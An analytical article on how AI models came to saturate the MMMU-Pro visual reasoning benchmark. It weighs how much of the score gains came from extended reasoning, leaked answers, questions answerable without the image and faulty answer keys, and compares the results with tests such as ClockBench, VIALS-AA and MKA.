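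On Vals's test, no model beat the best student expert's score of 88.6% until the summer of 2026. The highest score on 2 June was 88.27%, shared by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to LLM Reference. By 1 September, six models had exceeded 88.6%. Vals AI fairly describes the leading models as slightly above the human upper bound. At the best student expert's error rate, a model would get about 197 of the 1,730 questions wrong, and Claude Fable 5.1 got about 162 wrong.

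## What does the speed of saturation show?

Between GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.1, the error rate on 4-option MMMU-Pro fell by about three-quarters. The obvious explanation is that models became more capable. Scores may also have risen because answers leaked or because models can solve some questions without the image, while faulty questions may have held scores down.

### Longer reasoning

Scores jumped when the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Vals AI tested nine models with and without extended reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much the reasoning adds to scores.

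| Model | Without (%) | With (%) | Gain (points) | Reduction in errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 63.4 | 72.8 | 9.4 | 26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 63.7 | 72.7 | 9.0 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 68.0 | 71.9 | 3.9 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.7 | 77.5 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.5 | 75.1 | 3.6 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (September 2025) | 72.5 | 75.4 | 2.9 | 11 |
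| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4 | 74.9 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 79.5 | 80.8 | 1.3 | 6 |

The median gain from extended reasoning is 3.6 points. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.1 are 26.6 points apart, so even the largest gain is only about a third of that gap. The smallest gains could be noise, since each score has a standard deviation of about one point. Claude Opus 4.5 also used almost three times as many tokens per question to gain 1.9 points.

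These pairs probably understate the contribution of reasoning. Even the runs without extended reasoning included some reasoning, because Vals prompted the models to work step by step. Training on long chains of reasoning may also improve a model's short answers, which the pairs don't measure. But part of the gain may come from the higher token limit for reasoning models, which lets them finish answers that would otherwise be cut off.

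With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81.1%, 17 points above GPT-4o. Nearly two-thirds of the rise from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5.1 therefore did not require a model to reason at length when answering.

Longer reasoning seems to help with calculation and inference much more than with perception. Yuan and colleagues ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort on MMGist, a set of 7,262 questions they selected from 18 visual benchmarks. Between low and high effort, the average score rose from 38.9% to 49.1% on science and mathematics, and from 53.9% to 60.1% on the questions taken from MMMU and MMMU-Pro. On the three groups that mainly test perception, it rose by two points or less.

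In *DatBench*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast among small open models. The reasoning versions were about 37% more accurate than the standard versions on mathematics but 54% less accurate at reading text in images. The researchers attribute the loss to unproductive loops of reasoning, but they also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so some models may have run out of room before answering.

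If reasoning adds so little to perception, any improvement in reading images must have come mostly from other changes, such as better training data or image encoding. The mix of errors suggests that perception did improve. Annotators attributed 35% of GPT-4V's sampled MMMU errors to perception and 26% to reasoning. Yuan and colleagues attributed 22.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on MMGist to perception and 41.5% to reasoning. This comparison is loose because the questions and error categories differ. Developers also change many things at once between models, so the published scores don't show exactly how much of the rise came from perception, knowledge or reasoning.

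### Leaked answers

Developers train models on huge, undisclosed collections of web data. Outsiders can therefore look for leaks of benchmarks like MMMU only after training, for example by searching for overlapping strings of words, as Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj note in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025).

Contamination has been measured directly on similar benchmarks but not on MMMU. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) describes tests of 12 models on ScienceQA, MMStar (whose questions were selected to require the image) and three collections of captioned images. The results cannot be applied to MMMU, because leakage depends on where a benchmark's questions have appeared online.

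Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly without images when the prompt named the benchmark. They take this as a sign that models have learned the patterns of public datasets, including leaked test questions. The evidence is indirect because they ran this check on two biomedical benchmarks, not MMMU, and a model could also infer from a name like "MicroVQA" that the missing picture comes from a microscope.

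Leaked answers could account for the rise in scores only if the leak were large. GPT-4o got 36.0% of the 4-option MMMU-Pro questions wrong. To match Claude Fable 5.1's score through memorisation alone, it would have needed the answers to 74% of the questions it missed. A leak on that scale is hard to reconcile with the gains from extended reasoning, which should add little when a model has already memorised the answer.

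Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole rise, but it could easily explain the narrow lead over the best students, which would take much less of it. Suppose a model could solve 88.6% of the questions without memorised answers, the same share as the best expert baseline. It would reach Claude Fable 5.1's 90.6% by memorising the answers to about 35 of the 197 questions it could not solve.

A model that has memorised an MMMU answer can still recognise it among MMMU-Pro's ten options, so MMMU-Pro is not an independent check. New questions of equal difficulty would be a better test, and *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean counterpart of MMMU, comes close to providing them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 45% on a subset of KMMMU, compared with 87.6% on Vals's test. But the language, the Korean subject matter and the choice of questions may all have made that subset harder, so the gap can't be attributed to leaks.

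### Answers without images

Asadi and colleagues measure how far models can get on the text alone by dividing each model's score without images by its score with images. By this measure, GPT-5.1 keeps 63% of its MMMU-Pro accuracy without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps 73% and Gemini 3 Pro keeps 55%.

These ratios overstate the problem. The scores with images in the calculation are 76.0%, 68.0% and 81.0%, between 6 and 13 points below what Vals measured for the same models with four options. They are probably official MMMU-Pro scores, which come from the harder formats, whereas the runs without images used four options. The ratios also give credit for lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) offers a measure that removes chance from both scores:

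retained share = (score without image − chance) / (score with image − chance)

The table applies this formula to the 4-option format, where chance is 24.9%.

| Model | Without images, Asadi and colleagues (%) | With images, Vals AI (%) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 83.2 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 81.3 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 87.5 | 32 |

The two teams used different prompts, so these shares are approximate. They are still large for a benchmark whose designers had tried to remove such questions. But for all three models, the images add more to the score than the text adds above chance. Asadi and colleagues concluded the opposite from their uncorrected figures.

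Models' ability to answer questions without seeing the images also explains little of the rise. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro without images but six points higher with them. On the original MMMU, five mostly small models tested without images in 2026 averaged only six to eight points more than GPT-4V and Gemini Pro did in early 2024, while the leading score with images rose by about 27 points.

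Some models decline to answer when they notice that the image is missing. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three small models on MMStar. Without images, GPT-5 nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions. A low image-free score may therefore mean that the model declined to answer, not that the questions require the image.

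The same experiment shows why raw counts mislead in the other direction. The three models' combined accuracy was the same with and without the image on 20.2% of the questions. Degtiarev and colleagues then shuffled the image-free results among the questions to see how often such ties arise by chance, and got 17.0%. On more than half of the tied questions, every model was wrong both with and without the image.

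The weakness also varies across MMMU's subjects. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used only ten science and engineering subjects from MMMU because these had the highest share of questions that depend on the image. In the other subjects, more of the images only illustrate the text or give optional hints.

### Faulty questions

When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly loses a point, so key errors lower the highest score a model can reach through correct answers. The largest estimate of flawed questions in MMMU-Pro comes from Joshi and colleagues, who ran 27 small models on its 1,730 questions and found 855 that every model got wrong. GPT-5.2 then checked those 855 against the answer key and rejected 420, or 24.3% of the benchmark. It labeled 331 ambiguous, 256 wrongly keyed and 74 too blurry, with some questions in more than one category.

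This cannot be the share of unanswerable questions in the 4-option format. A model that guessed on those 420 questions and got all the others right would score about 82%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.6%, with about 162 wrong answers. Even if every wrong answer was among the 420, it matched the answer key on at least 258 of those questions.

Part of the explanation is that the filter was deliberately strict. Joshi and colleagues had plenty of questions and accepted that the judge would discard some valid ones. They also turned multiple-choice tests into open questions where they could, and they don't list MMMU-Pro as an exception. A question such as "Which style does this building represent?" may be clear only when the solver sees the options. The number of questions that every model missed also suggests that the options were removed. If 27 models guessed independently among ten options, all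 of them would miss a given question only 0.9²⁷, or about 6%, of the time.

Another possibility is that models have memorised some of the faulty answers. Questions with a clearly wrong answer key could reveal this, because a model that works out the answer should give a different one from the key.

The text-only MMLU provides a more moderate comparison. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors and a practical ceiling of about 96% for ArabicMMLU, a similar benchmark in Arabic. If 6.49% of MMMU-Pro's questions were faulty and models failed all of them, these would account for 18% of GPT-4o's errors but 69% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Filtering can raise the share of faulty questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that image-recognition models tend to misclassify. It reports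 that between 42% and 48% of the errors made by its five most accurate models fall on images that reviewers or AI judges flagged as mislabelled. MMMU-Pro's text-only filter could have had a milder effect of this kind, because it removed questions when models' answers matched the key, which is less likely when the key is wrong.

A question that every model fails isn't necessarily broken, though. Twelve models all failed 695 of the 23,250 questions in the pool behind MMGist, and human reviewers confirmed defects in only 27.8% of those 695. Agreement among models doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong either. When two of the models that Degtiarev and colleagues tested were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases.

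The ceiling for MMMU-Pro is therefore uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1's score suggests it is above 90%, unless memorisation inflated that score. If MMMU-Pro has the same error rate as MMLU, the ceiling would be in the mid-90s.

### Other visual tests

Models that score about 90% on MMMU-Pro do much worse on some other visual tasks. In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Reading a clock requires almost no specialist knowledge, so the gap was good evidence that the model lacked a visual skill. The figure predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and the gap may have narrowed since.

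In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 64%, on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of interpreting scientific images. The firm reports a score of 89% for the same model on MMMU-Pro. One VIALS-AA task asked models to estimate a protein's molecular weight from the position of a faint spot in an image. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 looked at images 20 times and drew reference lines, but apparently measured the printed label beside the spot instead of the spot.

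VIALS-AA is also scored more strictly than MMMU-Pro. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 161 tasks three times and gives credit only if all three answers are right. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% but solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, so its average for a single run must be between roughly 67% and 71%. The stricter scoring explains some of the gap between its VIALS-AA and MMMU-Pro scores, but probably not most of it.

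Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 57%, on Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which Google DeepMind developed. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54%. In MKA's 200 private tasks, models work from files such as architectural drawings and clinical scans to make finished products such as reports, spreadsheets or marked-up images. A model can search the web, run code and take up to 250 turns.

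Each MKA task has about 70 weighted criteria, but the headline score counts only those that the designers chose to separate strong models. It leaves out the basic ones that any good model should meet, so a score of 57% does not mean that a model fails 43% of the work. A model can also lose points for poor planning or a badly made spreadsheet after reading every drawing correctly. The results on VIALS-AA and MKA show that models still have much to improve in visual work, but the gap to 100% does not measure how much visual skill they lack.

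### What the pace implies

In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI argues that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. MMMU fits that description only loosely. Models took about 17 months to pass the medium expert baseline on the original benchmark, and Vals retired MMMU-Pro about two years after it was published.

The time to saturation also depends on where scores start. On MMMU's validation set, random choice scores 22.1% and the medium expert 82.6%. GPT-4V scored 56.8% when the benchmark appeared, so models had already covered 57% of the gap between chance and the medium expert. A test on which models begin near chance could take much longer to saturate at the same rate of improvement.

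Extrapolating the scores is risky because they cannot exceed 100%. The leading score on Vals's test rose by about 1.07 points a month, and a straight line would take it past 100% by mid-2027. Extrapolating the error rate instead avoids this problem, but its trend depends on how many questions are faulty. If none are, the error rate halved about every 13 months. If 5% of the questions are faulty and models always fail them, the avoidable errors fell from 31.0% to 4.4%, halving about every nine months. In that case the score would level off near 95% even if models kept improving at the same pace.

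Selecting harder questions from a benchmark can restore room for improvement for a while. For MMGist, Yuan and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without images, questions that nearly all models solved, and faulty ones. The average score of 27 models on the MMMU and MMMU-Pro questions fell from 72.9% to 40.3%. Much of this fall was inevitable because the team had removed questions that models got right. Across the whole set, the ranking of models hardly changed. The lower scores are not evidence of a weakness that the original test had missed.

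Yue and colleagues regard a high MMMU score as necessary but not sufficient for expert-level AI. The results on ClockBench, VIALS-AA and MKA support the claim that it is not sufficient, because models with strong exam scores have still read clocks poorly and left professional work incomplete. Whether a high score is necessary depends on what "expert" means. A high score across all 30 subjects is necessary only for a system meant to match experts in every one of them. A radiologist could be an expert without being able to read sheet music or analyse a transistor circuit, and none of the students behind the human baselines answered questions in more than one subject.
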